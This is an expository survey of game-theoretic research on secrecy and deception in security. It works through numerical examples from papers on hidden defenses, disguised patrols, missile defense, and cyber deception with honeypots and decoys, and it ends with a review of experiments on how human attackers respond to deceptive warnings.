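*Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) gives the attacker a different secret, which is the simplified map he uses to plan his route. Each of the two possible maps groups squares into blocks, and he has to behave the same way throughout each block. One map is detailed near the start and coarse near the target, while the other is the reverse. The defender watches him for six steps and then puts up one of two barriers. Barrier 1 is more effective against an attacker using the first map, and barrier 2 against one using the second. Amounts in this game are payoffs to the attacker, who loses 0.1 for each step and gains 1 for reaching the target.

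The two maps are equally likely. An attacker with the second map always takes the same path. An attacker with the first map takes that path 36% of the time and otherwise takes one that reveals which map he has. When the defender sees the shared path, she assigns a probability of 0.264 to his having the first map. Either barrier then gives him an expected payoff of −0.141 for the rest of the game, so she is indifferent between them.

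The first two columns below give the attacker's payoff after the sixth step if he has taken the common path.

| Attacker's map | Barrier 1 | Barrier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.800 | 0.093 |
| Second | 0.095 | −0.225 |

If he always took the common path, her belief would stay at 0.5 and she would choose barrier 1. His average for the whole game would be about −0.88, which is better than the −0.978 he gets when she knows his map but worse than the −0.841 he gets from imitating 36% of the time. As in Pan's example, revealing nothing provides most of the benefit, here about 70%.

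Guan and colleagues assume that the attacker commits to his strategy first and that the defender, when indifferent, chooses each barrier half the time. Without commitment, an attacker with the first map would always imitate, because imitating would give him −0.35 after the sixth step instead of −0.67. The defender could remove this incentive by choosing barrier 1 about 85% of the time, which would leave the overall average unchanged.

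The timing here is closer to that of Pan's defender. The attacker conceals his map until the defender has made her only decision, and he can use the map freely once the barrier is up. How he conceals it depends on the prior. If the first map has a probability of 0.8, an attacker who has it imitates the other type only 9% of the time, which again moves her belief to about 0.26. If its probability is 0.2, raising her belief to 0.26 would require an attacker with the second map to leave the common path sometimes. But that map is coarse near the obstacles, and an attacker who randomized there could get stuck. Both types therefore always take the common path, the belief stays at 0.2, and the defender puts up barrier 2.

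## Showing or hiding where the defenses are

In Pan's game, chance picked the real asset, and in Powell's, it decided how vulnerable a site was. A defender who deploys her own forces creates the secret herself by choosing where to put them. She may also be able to choose which of them the attacker sees. She could camouflage them all, or show a few in the hope of sending him to the wrong place.

### Three units and two targets

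In *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000) studied whether a defender should show or hide her defenses in a zero-sum game. The defender divides three units between two equally valuable targets, and the attacker attacks one target. His loss depends on how many units are there. The defender wants that loss to be high, so payoffs are given from her side.

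| Units at the attacked target | Payoff to the defender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | c₁ | 0.4 |
| 2 | c₂ | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the attacker sees nothing, he tosses a coin to choose a target, and the defender tosses a coin to choose which target gets more units. Her average payoff is (c₁ + c₂)/2 if she splits the units two and one, and 1/2 if she keeps all three together. In the example, splitting them is better and gives her 0.6.

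Now suppose she can show him one unit while the others stay invisible. She might show the only unit at the weaker target, hoping that he will attack the other target and meet two units there. Hespanha and colleagues call an attacker naive if he avoids the target where he sees a unit. A counter-deceptive attacker goes there because he thinks she is trying to scare him away from the weaker target. A blind attacker ignores what he sees.

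The defender gains nothing from the display, because an attacker who doesn't see it can still limit her to 0.6 by tossing a coin. Rabinovich and colleagues reached the same conclusion about a ranger whose only secret is where her guards are.

### How much to show

Real surveillance sometimes finds camouflaged units and misses exposed ones. Let p be the chance that the attacker detects a unit the defender shows, and q the chance that he detects one she hides. His sensors report a target as defended if they pick up at least one unit there, but they can't count units.

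Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.6. If the defender hides everything, the two units at the stronger target trigger a report 84% of the time, and the single unit at the weaker target does so 60% of the time. A naive attacker, who tosses a coin when the two readings agree, attacks the weaker target 62% of the time. The defender's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.552.

She can cancel his advantage by making the weaker target just as noticeable. If she shows the lone unit 80% of the time, it triggers a report with probability

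0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

A report is now equally likely at either target, so the attacker's belief about which one is weaker stays at 1/2 whatever his sensors detect. He can do no better than choose a target at random, and the defender's payoff returns to 0.6.

When c₁ + c₂ is at least 1 and two hidden units are harder to detect than one shown unit, the equilibrium that Hespanha and colleagues give has her show the lone unit with probability

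q(1 − q) / (p − q).

The next table keeps p at 0.9 and uses the example's payoffs. The attacker knows the defender's rule and makes the best use of his sensors.

| Chance of detecting a hidden unit (q) | How often to show the lone unit | Payoff from best rule | Payoff if she hides everything | Payoff if she always shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.420 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.492 |
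| 0.4 | 48% | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.548 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.588 |
| 0.8 | always | 0.588 | 0.568 | 0.588 |

The better the attacker's sensors are at finding hidden units, the more the defender should show. If his sensors never find any, a unit that she shows only at the weaker target reveals which target is weaker. As his sensors improve, the two hidden units reveal the stronger target, so she has to draw more attention to the weaker one to compensate.

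Up to a q of about 0.68, the attacker should ignore his sensors, even though they can detect more than half of the hidden units. This holds only because the defender adjusts her display to the sensors. If she shows too little, he should avoid the target with a sensor report, and if she shows too much, he should attack it. Better camouflage would not help her in this range, because the right display already protects her completely against the sensors.

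Above 0.68, the stronger target triggers more reports even if the defender always shows the lone unit. Hespanha and colleagues call the sensors reliable when two hidden units are at least as easy to detect as one shown unit, or 2q − q² ≥ p. The attacker should then be naive, and the defender should still show the lone unit every time to limit how much he learns.

*Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha's later chapter on the same game, describes deception as a way to remove information from the attacker's observations. In the range where the attacker should ignore his sensors, he knows exactly how often the defender shows the lone unit and has no false beliefs, so she deceives him only in the sense that his sensors no longer help him.

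### When a display costs too much

To show a unit at the weaker target, the defender must have one there. Placing it there can lower her payoff if two units give poor protection. Suppose c₁ is 0.2 and c₂ is 0.6. Without sensors, she would keep all three units together, because that gives her a payoff of 0.5 and splitting them gives only 0.4. But three hidden units in one place are easy to notice, and keeping them together leaves her no unit to show at the empty target.

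In equilibrium, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, the defender keeps the units together and hidden 31% of the time, and splits them and shows the lone unit the other 69%. The attacker is naive 28% of the time and otherwise blind, and her payoff is 0.431. His sensors help him even though they are far from reliable, because she would have to give up too much protection to make them useless.

### Defenses that the attacker does not suspect

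The attacker in these games knows how many units the defender has and that she may hide them. *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) estimates the value of secrecy against an attacker who knows much less. In its model, the defender positions ships and land batteries that can shoot down missiles. In the basic version, the attacker sees every position and which interceptors she has reserved for which missiles. She chooses the plan that minimizes the damage from his best attack.

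To estimate the value of hiding some of the defenses, Brown and colleagues remove the hidden ones from the model and find the attack that would do the most damage. They hold that attack fixed, put the hidden defenses where they work best against it, and compare the damage with that in the basic version. The next table gives the expected damage in two hypothetical North Korean attacks on South Korea and Japan. Each of the 12 targets faces at most one missile in the lighter attack and up to ten in the heavier one.

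| What the attacker sees | Lighter attack | Heavier attack |
|---|---|---|
| There are no defenses | 103.0 | 829.9 |
| Positions and interceptor plans | 22.7 | 456.1 |
| Positions only | 1.0 | 394.4 |
| Positions of land batteries only | not given | 355.5 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 152.2 |

In the heavier attack, complete secrecy appears to cut the damage by two-thirds. In the lighter one, hiding the positions adds nothing once the interceptor plans are secret. A real defender can get some of the benefit of secret plans without secrecy, by waiting to see which missiles are coming before she assigns interceptors. The figures for partly hidden defenses are calculated for an attacker who plans as if he could see everything, so one who expected the defender to change her plans might do more damage.

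Zhuang and colleagues object that when Brown's defender chooses secrecy, the attacker doesn't know what her options are. Models of secrecy usually assume that he knows her options but not which one she chose. The difference matters because an attacker who has never heard of the hidden ships has no beliefs about them to update.

A small example from Brown and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The defender has two targets and two interceptors, the attacker has two missiles, and every weapon works perfectly. The paper gives the result when the attacker sees the interceptors, and the other two rows follow from the same assumptions.

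| What the attacker knows | Expected number of targets lost |
|---|---|
| Where the interceptors are | 1 |
| That there are two, but not where | 2/3 |
| Nothing, so he assumes there are none | 0 |

An attacker with two missiles who expects no defense sends one at each of two targets, and the defender stops both with one interceptor at each. If the attacker knows she has two interceptors, he also considers sending both missiles at one target. Each side then has three possible plans, and the defender loses one target unless her plan matches his. If both choose at random, their plans match a third of the time, so only a third of the apparent gain from secrecy remains.

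Even that third depends on her being unpredictable. If she always puts one interceptor at each target, he can work this out and send both missiles at one target, so secrecy gains her nothing. Brown and colleagues' procedure produces a single best placement for the hidden defenses, so an attacker who knew which defenses she had could repeat the calculation. Their figure for complete secrecy is therefore a best case, as they say themselves.

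Complete surprise sometimes happens. In *Application and Value of Deception*, Hespanha cites the D-Day landings, when Allied diversions led Hitler to delay sending several divisions to Normandy. But a defender who relies on surprise is betting that the attacker will miss something he could have worked out.

### Lying about an investment

In the model of Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker updates his beliefs. The game isn't zero-sum, because the attacker loses something by attacking that the defender doesn't gain. Earlier work by Zhuang and Bier suggests that a defender should tell the truth about her defenses if the attacker already knows her costs and strengths and honesty is the cheapest option. The newer model therefore gives her something to hide besides her defenses.

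In one version, the game lasts two periods and the target is worth 20 to each side. In each period, the defender either pays for police patrols, which limit an attack's chance of success to 1/3, or builds a barrier, which limits it to 1/2. Half of the barrier's strength carries over to the next period. Patrols cost no more than a barrier for 90% of defenders and 4 more for the other 10%, perhaps because voters dislike them. The defender can tell the truth for free, stay silent at a cost of 1, or lie at a cost of 2.

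Suppose an attack costs the attacker 8. In the first period, a defender with expensive patrols builds a barrier and claims to have patrols. He hears the same claim from every defender, so he expects an attack to succeed with probability

0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35.

That is worth 7 to him, so he stays away. If she admitted to the barrier, an attack would be worth 10 to him, so he would attack. She loses 2 by lying, which is less than the 4 she would lose by running real patrols or the 10 she would lose on average in an attack.

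If the attacker never finds out what the defender built, she lies in the first period when an attack costs 8 and in both periods when it costs 9. She tells the truth when an attack costs 6, because he attacks whatever she says, and when it costs 10, because he never attacks.

If the attacker finds out after the first period, the defender still gains from lying when the cost of attacking is 8. By the time he finds out, the strength carried over from the first barrier helps to deter him. At a cost of 6, she tells the truth in the first period, when he would attack anyway, and lies in the second, when a claim of patrols deters him. She now tells the truth throughout only at costs such as 4, where he always attacks, and 10, where he never does.

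Silence has a different purpose in another version, where 10% of defenders have unusually effective patrols. When an attack costs 4, these defenders accept a cost to stay silent in the first period, so that the attacker can tell them apart from weaker defenders and leave them alone in the second period.

This result is less convincing than the one about lying. A weak defender could copy the silence, losing 1 to avoid a later loss of about 6. The paper's algorithm computes the attacker's belief separately for each combination of signals, so the attacker in effect notices when weak defenders start copying, even though he can't observe the change.

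Zhuang and colleagues found only a few cases where the defender lies or stays silent in equilibrium, and none where her secret affected only her future payoffs. They describe such equilibria as "relatively rare" compared with how often people use secrecy and deception in practice. They suspect the difference is partly because real attackers and defenders are less rational than the model assumes.

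### Disguised patrols and announced patrols

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) compares hiding some defenses with announcing them all. In its example, the defender is a police station that protects three districts, A, B and C, with one patrol on half of all days and two on the rest. The game is zero-sum. The defender loses 12 if A or B is attacked without a patrol there, 2 if C is, and nothing if the attack meets a patrol. She can put a second patrol in plain clothes but can't pretend to have one that doesn't exist.

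If she announces how many patrols she has and the odds that each district is covered, her results are:

- With one patrol, she covers A and B half the time each and loses 6.
- With two, she covers A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. All three districts are then equally attractive to the attacker, and she loses 1.5.

Her average loss is 3.75. If she instead always disguises the second patrol, the attacker sees one patrol every day. She still covers A or B at random when she has one patrol, and she covers both when she has two. The attacker expects to gain 3 from attacking A or B and only 2 from attacking C, so he attacks A or B. She loses an average of 6 on one-patrol days and nothing on the others, which lowers her overall average loss to 3.

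The defender loses 6 if the attacker is sure that she has one patrol, 1.5 if he is sure that she has two, and 3 if he thinks both equally likely. When both are equally likely, revealing the number would make her lose 3.75 on average, so she shouldn't reveal anything. Guo and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game of this kind, she loses no more in an equilibrium with disguise than by announcing, however many patrols she has.

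The comparison can change when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose she gains 8 from catching an attacker in C, while his payoffs stay the same. On a two-patrol day, her announced odds make him indifferent between the districts, and Guo and colleagues assume that he then picks the one she prefers, which is C. She gains 0.5 on average. With disguise, he never goes to C, so she gets 0.

Guo and colleagues also tested random games with 20 targets and one to eight patrols, averaging the results of 1,000 games at each setting. They varied a weight that is 1 when the game is zero-sum and 0 when the two sides' payoffs are unrelated. On average, disguise was better when the weight was above about 0.93, and announcement was better below that. Replacing roughly 7% of the defender's zero-sum payoff with an unrelated one was enough to reverse the advice, though the exact threshold depends on how they generated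 the payoffs.

Disguise helped a defender least when her strength was about average, because an attacker who doesn't know her strength plans for an average opponent anyway. In zero-sum games with 30 targets, the disguise strategy still performed well when the attacker misjudged payoffs by up to 20% or picked a target at random up to 20% of the time.

Announcing patrols reveals their number but gives the defender the benefit of commitment, while disguising them does neither. When neither option involved commitment, disguising patrols did better than revealing their number at every weight tested. A defender who could commit to both a rule for disguising patrols and the odds of covering each district could do at least as well as with either option. But the attacker would have to learn how often she disguises patrols, and Guo and colleagues doubt that real attackers can watch that closely.

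Hiding how a system works can also drive away people who would help protect it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use a game that is not zero-sum to model hackers who look for flaws in open and closed systems. They prove that with enough hackers, closed systems are more likely than open ones to be successfully attacked, because the extra effort of finding flaws in them deters those who would report a flaw more than those who would exploit it.

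### Placing forces in the open

A strong defender can sometimes gain by showing her forces, even in a zero-sum game. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) consider two sides that divide resources among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. One side can first place resources openly on a battlefield but can't move them afterwards. The other must match them or withdraw from that battlefield. Both then divide their remaining resources among the other battlefields without seeing each other's choices.

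Without open placement, a side with x times its opponent's resources (x ≥ 1) expects to win a share 1 − 1/(2x) of the total value. With three times the resources, that is 83%. If one battlefield is worth 55% of the total, the stronger side can openly place slightly more there than its opponent's whole budget. The opponent then has to withdraw from that battlefield, and the stronger side still has almost twice as much as its opponent for the rest. It can expect about 75% of the remaining value, for a total of 89%. With only one and a half times the resources, the same move would lower its share from 67% to 66%.

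Some of this gain comes from how the game's rules treat budgets. When both sides choose in secret, a budget limits only their average spending, so the weaker side can occasionally send an unusually large force to the most valuable battlefield. It can't do this against an open placement, which it has to match with the resources it actually has. Paarporn and colleagues prove that if both sides value the battlefields equally, the weaker side never gains by placing resources openly.

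## An intruder who does not know whether he has been detected

When a defender hides her patrols, the attacker has to guess where they are. An attacker who has broken into her computer network also has to guess whether she has detected him. If she has, she can throw him out, which reveals the detection, or leave him in the network and try to keep him busy where he does no harm. Karel Horák, Quanyan Zhu and Branislav Bošanský modeled this choice as a zero-sum game in 2017. Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues adapted their game in *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception* (2018).

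### Engaging or blocking

The network has several layers. Databases with confidential files are in the middle, and the last layer controls physical equipment. The intruder starts outside. At each step he can break into the next layer, steal a little data without attracting attention, or take down the layer he has reached. A takedown does the most damage, but it gives him away, and he has to leave and start again. He always knows which layer he is in, but not whether the defender has detected him.

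The defender can do nothing until she detects the intruder. After that, she chooses at each step between *blocking* him and *engaging* him, which means leaving him in the network and deceiving him. The two sides act at the same time. The table gives her loss when he is in layer i, so a negative number is a gain.

| Intruder's action | She hasn't detected him | She engages him | She blocks him |
|---|---|---|---|
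| Break into the next layer | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Steal data | 15i | −2 | 0 |
| Take down the layer | 25i | 25i | 0 |

In layer 4, the defender loses 60 from a theft if she hasn't detected the intruder, but gains 2 if she is engaging him. She loses 100 from a takedown even if she is engaging him. So she wants him to keep stealing, which he will do only while he thinks she probably hasn't detected him.

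### When to act as if she had seen nothing

Ahmadi and colleagues don't say how the defender's choice should depend on the intruder's belief, but we can work out a small case from the losses in their paper. Suppose that the intruder is in layer 4 with two moves left, that a block or a takedown ends the game, and that the defender makes no new detections between the moves. Let q be the probability the intruder assigns to having been detected.

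On the last move he takes the layer down, because a takedown never does less damage than a theft. If she has detected him, she blocks him. On the first move, suppose she engages a detected intruder with probability x. Her expected loss over both moves then depends on his plan:

- steal now and take the layer down next: 160(1 − q) − 2qx
- take the layer down now: 100(1 − q) + 100qx.

If the defender always engages, the intruder does better to steal first when q is below 60/162, or about 0.37. Above that, he would take the layer down at once. She therefore has to block him often enough to make the two plans equally good.

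| Belief that she has detected him | How often she engages | Belief after a move without a block | Loss under the best rule | Loss if she always blocks | Loss if she always engages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 | 127.6 | 128 | 127.6 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.37 | 79.4 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.37 | 47.6 | 48 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 7% | 0.37 | 15.9 | 16 | 100 |

The defender should act as if she had seen nothing unless the intruder puts the chance that he has been detected above 0.37, in which case she should sometimes block him openly. If 100 intruders each put that chance at 0.5, she has detected 50 of them. She blocks about 21 and engages the other 29, who can't tell whether they are among the 50 she hasn't detected. An intruder who isn't blocked therefore lowers his estimate to 29/79, or 0.37, while one who is blocked raises it to 1, because she can't block someone she hasn't found.

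The best rule hardly improves on always blocking, because each theft by an engaged intruder gains the defender only 2. Engagement is worth more if a blocked intruder can start again, since it also delays his next attack. If each move of delay is worth 20 to her, engaging at a belief of 0.2 saves her 4.4 instead of 0.4. But the threshold then drops from 0.37 to 0.25, because staying to steal delays his next attack, which makes him more willing to take the layer down and leave.

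### Games in which only one side sees the state

The network game is a *one-sided partially observable stochastic game*, as defined by Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019) in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. In such a game, each stage has one of a finite number of states, and both players choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine the current payoff and the probabilities of each possible next state and of what the less informed player will observe. The other player sees everything except the action her opponent is about to take. Future payoffs are discounted by a factor γ per stage. In the network game, the state is the intruder's layer together with whether the defender has detected him.

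If both players had private information, each would need beliefs about the state, about the other's beliefs, and so on. Here the defender knows everything the intruder has observed, so she can work out what he believes. His belief is then the common information belief, and the value of the game depends only on that:

V(belief) = min over her rules, max over his actions, of [expected damage now + γ × expected V(his next belief)].

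This game can go on forever, so it has no last stage from which to work backward, as the lookout's fifteen-stage game did. A computer instead has to start with a rough estimate of V and improve it. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave a method for doing this and proved that it converges to optimal strategies. The method keeps two curves, one never above the true value and one never below it, and narrows the gap between them.

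The lower curve is built from fixed plans for the intruder. Each plan guarantees him some damage if she has detected him and some if she hasn't, so his guarantee is a straight line as a function of his belief. At each belief, the lower curve follows the highest line found so far. The upper curve uses line segments to join upper limits on the value at particular beliefs. The value is convex in his belief, so it can't rise above those segments.

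The two-move game shows how the curves meet. The true loss at a belief of 0.5 is 79.4.

| What the computer has found | Lower bound at 0.5 | Upper bound at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan of an immediate takedown, and the values at beliefs of 0 and 1 | 50 | 80 |
| Also the plan of stealing first | 79 | 80 |
| Also the value at a belief of 0.37 | 79 | 79.4 |
| Also a plan that mixes an immediate takedown (2%) with stealing first (98%) | 79.4 | 79.4 |

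In a larger game, most beliefs hardly matter, so the method is designed to spend little time on them. It starts from the intruder's initial belief and solves the current stage as a linear program, using the lower curve to estimate later payoffs. Of the beliefs the intruder could hold next, it picks the one where the gap between the two curves most exceeds the permitted error, and repeats the step there. As it goes, it adds lines and points to the curves. The permitted error grows with each stage because later payoffs count for less. With γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 1 at the start, a gap of 2.9 is acceptable ten stages later. The method stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough.

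This method can still be impractical when there are too many states. Horák and colleagues (2019) study a network game with the roles reversed, in which the intruder sees everything and the defender doesn't know which machines he controls. She places a *honeypot*, a trap disguised as part of the real system, on one connection at a time. With 20 machines, there are 262,145 states. Horák and colleagues replace the defender's belief over all these states with one probability per machine. In their experiments, this let them solve far larger networks and changed the results by less than 1%.

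Games are harder to solve when neither side sees everything. In *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) extended the bounding method to these games and proved that it comes within any chosen error of the solution in finite time.

### What the experiments found

Ahmadi and colleagues instead generated up to 1,000 strategies for the intruder, then searched for the defender's policy with the lowest loss against whichever one hurt her most. Their model of a four-layer network has 49 states, and the whole calculation took about seven minutes. The table gives the defender's expected loss against the most damaging of the 1,000 strategies.

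| Defender's policy | 4 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | 341.7 | 308.1 |
| Always engage | 304.1 | 313.9 |
| Best policy found | 282.2 | 261.5 |

In the four-layer network, the best policy is to engage the intruder in the first two layers and block him after that. This reduces the loss by 7% compared with always engaging and by 17% compared with always blocking. The best policy probably changes with depth because the defender has more to lose in the deeper layers. If she engages the intruder and he takes the layer down, she loses 25 or 50 in the first two layers, but 75 or 100 in the last two.

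This policy never randomizes, which would be a weakness against an intruder who knew it. If he reached layer 3 and was not blocked, he would know that the defender had not detected him, and he could steal safely until she did. The two-move calculation suggests that she should sometimes leave a detected intruder unblocked at layer 3, so that he remains unsure whether he has been detected.

The defender is also not guaranteed to keep its loss to 282.2. The best policy lost 228.6 against ten intruder strategies and 256.8 against 100, so an intruder free to choose any strategy might do more damage. The method lets the defender see what the intruder remembers, which a real defender could not.

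All these figures come from calculations on a model. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, notes that researchers had evaluated provably optimal response systems only in theory or in simulation. Hammar's work includes one-sided games of this kind and tests the resulting strategies on an emulated network.

### How many decoys, and how busy

The defender can also make the attacker doubt whether the machines he finds are real. In Xu, Chen and colleagues' *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), each machine is either real or a decoy, and the attacker sees only whether it looks busy or quiet. Real machines have work to do, so the defender can't change how often they are busy. She chooses how many decoys to add and how often they look busy. In the paper's numerical example, the attacker gets a payoff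 of 0 if he leaves a machine alone.

| Machine | Defender, if he attacks | Attacker, if he attacks | Defender, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy decoy | 15 | −110 | −85 |
| Quiet decoy | 5 | −20 | −5 |
| Busy real machine | −40 | 30 | 0 |
| Quiet real machine | −20 | 10 | 0 |

The game is not zero-sum. Each side gains what the other loses from an attack itself, but each decoy also costs the defender 5 to run, plus another 80 if it looks busy, and each attack costs the attacker 10. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, suggest that a defender who doesn't know her opponent's payoffs can assume a zero-sum game as a worst case. That assumption would be very cautious here, because the attacker avoids a quiet machine once he thinks the probability that it is a decoy has reached 1/3, whereas if attacking cost him nothing he would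 keep attacking until it reached 2/3.

For a busy machine, the attacker's limit is about 0.21, because busy decoys do him much more harm. If real machines are busy half the time, Xu and colleagues' formulas give three kinds of equilibrium, depending on the share of machines that are decoys.

| Share of decoys | How often decoys look busy | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines |
|---|---|---|---|
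| Below 12% | always | all | all |
| 12% to 28% | from always down to 35% | 90% | all |
| Above 28% | less than 35% | 80% | none |

The best share of decoys is just above 28%. At that point the attacker stops attacking quiet machines, and the defender's total loss per real machine is 17.9, compared with 30 if she had no decoys. More decoys would only add to her running costs.

When 28% of the machines are decoys, a decoy looks busy 35% of the time, compared with 50% for a real machine. The defender doesn't make the decoys imitate real machines perfectly because looking busy is expensive. Seeing a busy machine lowers the attacker's belief that it is a decoy from 28% to 21%, and seeing a quiet one raises it to 33%. These are the two beliefs at which he is indifferent about attacking, so the decoys' behavior, like the lookout's best signals, shifts his belief as far as possible without changing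 his decision.

Xu and colleagues prove that the best share of decoys is always at one of the two thresholds, and report that it switches to the lower one when real machines are busy more than 79% of the time. For machines that are busy 85% of the time, they recommend about 19% decoys. This recommendation seems to result from an error in one of their formulas. With their payoffs and machines this busy, the loss per real machine is 33.5 at the recommended share, but only 28.7 just above the upper threshold of 23.5%. With the payoffs in the table, the upper threshold is better however busy the real machines are.

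They also simulated players who respond to how often the other side has taken each action so far, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Over 100,000 rounds, both sides settled close to the predicted behavior. The simulated attacker had a good deal of help because he knew the share of decoys and how often real machines are busy.

### What the attacker knows about the defense

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, ask how much an attacker gains in a zero-sum game from knowing where the detectors are. The defender puts detectors on a few points in a network, and the attacker, who is already inside, tries to reach a target before she comes back. His payoff is his probability of success. The paper compares an attacker who knows where the detectors are, one who knows nothing and considers every placement equally likely,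 and one who has formed his own probabilities. Kouam and Rass call these probabilities accurate in the abstract, but in their model the defender plants them through deliberate leaks, and they may be wrong.

In the paper's small example, two short routes to the target run through B and C, and each succeeds 80% of the time if it has no detector. A longer route through D and E succeeds 35% of the time. The defender has one detector. The first and last rows below correspond to the paper's example, with two swapped routes corrected. The other rows follow from the same numbers.

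| What the attacker knows | Where she puts the detector | Chance that he succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its location | Anywhere | 80% |
| The true odds of each location | B or C, by tossing a coin | 40% |
| Nothing, so he tosses a coin between B and C | B or C | 40% |
| Planted odds that make C look slightly riskier | B | 0% |

Hiding the detector halves the attacker's chances even if he knows the odds. The rest of the gain depends on predicting what he will do, as it did when the attacker did not suspect the missile defenses. An attacker who knows nothing, but always takes route B when the routes look equal, is as easy to stop as one who believes the odds the defender planted.

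Kouam and Rass leave out the coin toss because they think network staff need clear instructions and would struggle to carry out random ones. An attacker with accurate probabilities can work out a fixed location, so his chances go back up to 80%.

A defender who plants beliefs in an attacker and plans for them provably does at least as well as she would against an attacker who knows everything, since false beliefs can't help him. The proof assumes that he holds the kind of beliefs she planned for. If he finds out where the detectors are, a placement designed to exploit his mistakes may be worse for her than the cautious one.

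How much the intruder's knowledge matters also depends on the network. Kouam and Rass tested their strategies on models of two robots and a deliberately vulnerable web application. They assumed that detectors never fail and that the attacker takes two steps on average between the defender's visits. One of the robots, a warehouse vehicle, has few routes to its critical parts, and most of them pass through the same points. The best placement of detectors there was the same for all three attackers, and so was their chance of success. With five detectors, that chance was 2.5%, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

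The web application has 33 points and several independent routes to its targets, so no single detector can cover every route. The best placement there did depend on what the attacker knew, and the placement designed for a fully informed attacker did worse than another placement would have against an attacker with planted beliefs.

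## Whether human attackers update as the models assume

The best signals in these games often leave the attacker just short of changing his plan, so a small error in predicting his beliefs can lead to a significant loss, as it did for the lookout in the fifteen-stage game. It therefore matters whether people update their beliefs from signals by Bayes' rule. In a zero-sum game, a defender who has prepared for the best-informed attacker has some protection, because an attacker who misreads her signals can't do more damage than one who reads them correctly. Most of the games researchers have tested on people are not exactly zero-sum, so the defender doesn't have that protection there.

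### The Insider Attack Game

Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested the warnings designed by Xu and colleagues on people recruited online. Players acted as employees stealing data from company computers. On each turn they picked one of six computers, two of which security analysts were monitoring. The screen showed what they would gain from each computer if it was unmonitored, what they would lose if it was monitored, and how often the analysts monitored it. After picking, they might get a warning that the computer was monitored, and could either attack or withdraw for no points. They played four rounds of 25 turns, with new computers in each round, and earned two cents a point.

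The defender lost 1 when a player attacked an unmonitored computer and gained nothing when she caught him, so warnings could help her. Warnings appeared at every monitored computer and, on average, at half of the unmonitored ones. This made an attack after a warning worth nothing to the player on average, and the theory assumes that he withdraws in that case. One group saw no warnings, a second saw them, and a third also learned what percentage of the warnings at a given computer were false.

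| Group | Players | Attack rate in theory | Actual attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| Warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Warnings, with the percentage that are false | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

Cooney, Wang and colleagues used the same game in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*. Players should never have attacked after a warning, but they did so a little over 70% of the time, and they attacked more than 96% of the time when no warning appeared. The warnings still deterred some attacks. Players attacked about 80% of the unmonitored computers they picked, compared with nearly all of them when there were no warnings, though the theory predicts 50%.

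### Why an attack after a warning proves little

In the first round, attacking one of the computers gained a player 5 points if it was unmonitored and lost him 5 if it was monitored. The analysts monitored it 36% of the time. In 100 visits, a player would get 36 true warnings, 36 false ones and 28 visits without a warning. If he obeyed every warning, he would attack 28 times and gain 140 points. If he ignored them all, he would gain 320 points and lose 180, for the same net gain of 140.

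The researchers made attacking after a warning very slightly unprofitable, so a player with perfectly accurate beliefs had almost no reason to prefer one policy to the other. Players may have attacked so often because they misjudged the warnings, but they may also have judged them correctly and enjoyed the gamble, or ignored them. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking players how likely they thought it was that the computer was monitored.

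Attackers' willingness to gamble may also depend on the task. In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception*, the defender disguised machines on a more realistic network, and attackers instead generally preferred certainty to risk. Such attackers would withdraw after a warning that made an attack worth nothing on average.

Cranford and colleagues found no difference in players' total scores between the groups. The design nearly guarantees this, because warnings of this kind leave an attacker's expected gain unchanged as long as he attacks when he sees no warning.

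### A model built from memories

To explain the players' choices, Cranford and colleagues used a computer model that stores past attacks and their results. It averages the results of attacking in similar situations and attacks if the average is above zero. It never calculates the probability that a computer is monitored. Recent and frequent experiences count for more in the average. A memory's weight falls with the square root of its age, so one that is four times as old counts half as much. Once a warning appears, the model does not use the details of the computer, because the message hid them from the players.

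The model also stores the outcome it expected. If it expects to gain 2 points from an attack and instead loses 5, it stores both numbers, which average −1.5, so the loss discourages further attacks less than a memory of −5 alone would. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias. *Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model attacks about 79% of the time with stored expectations and 49% without them.

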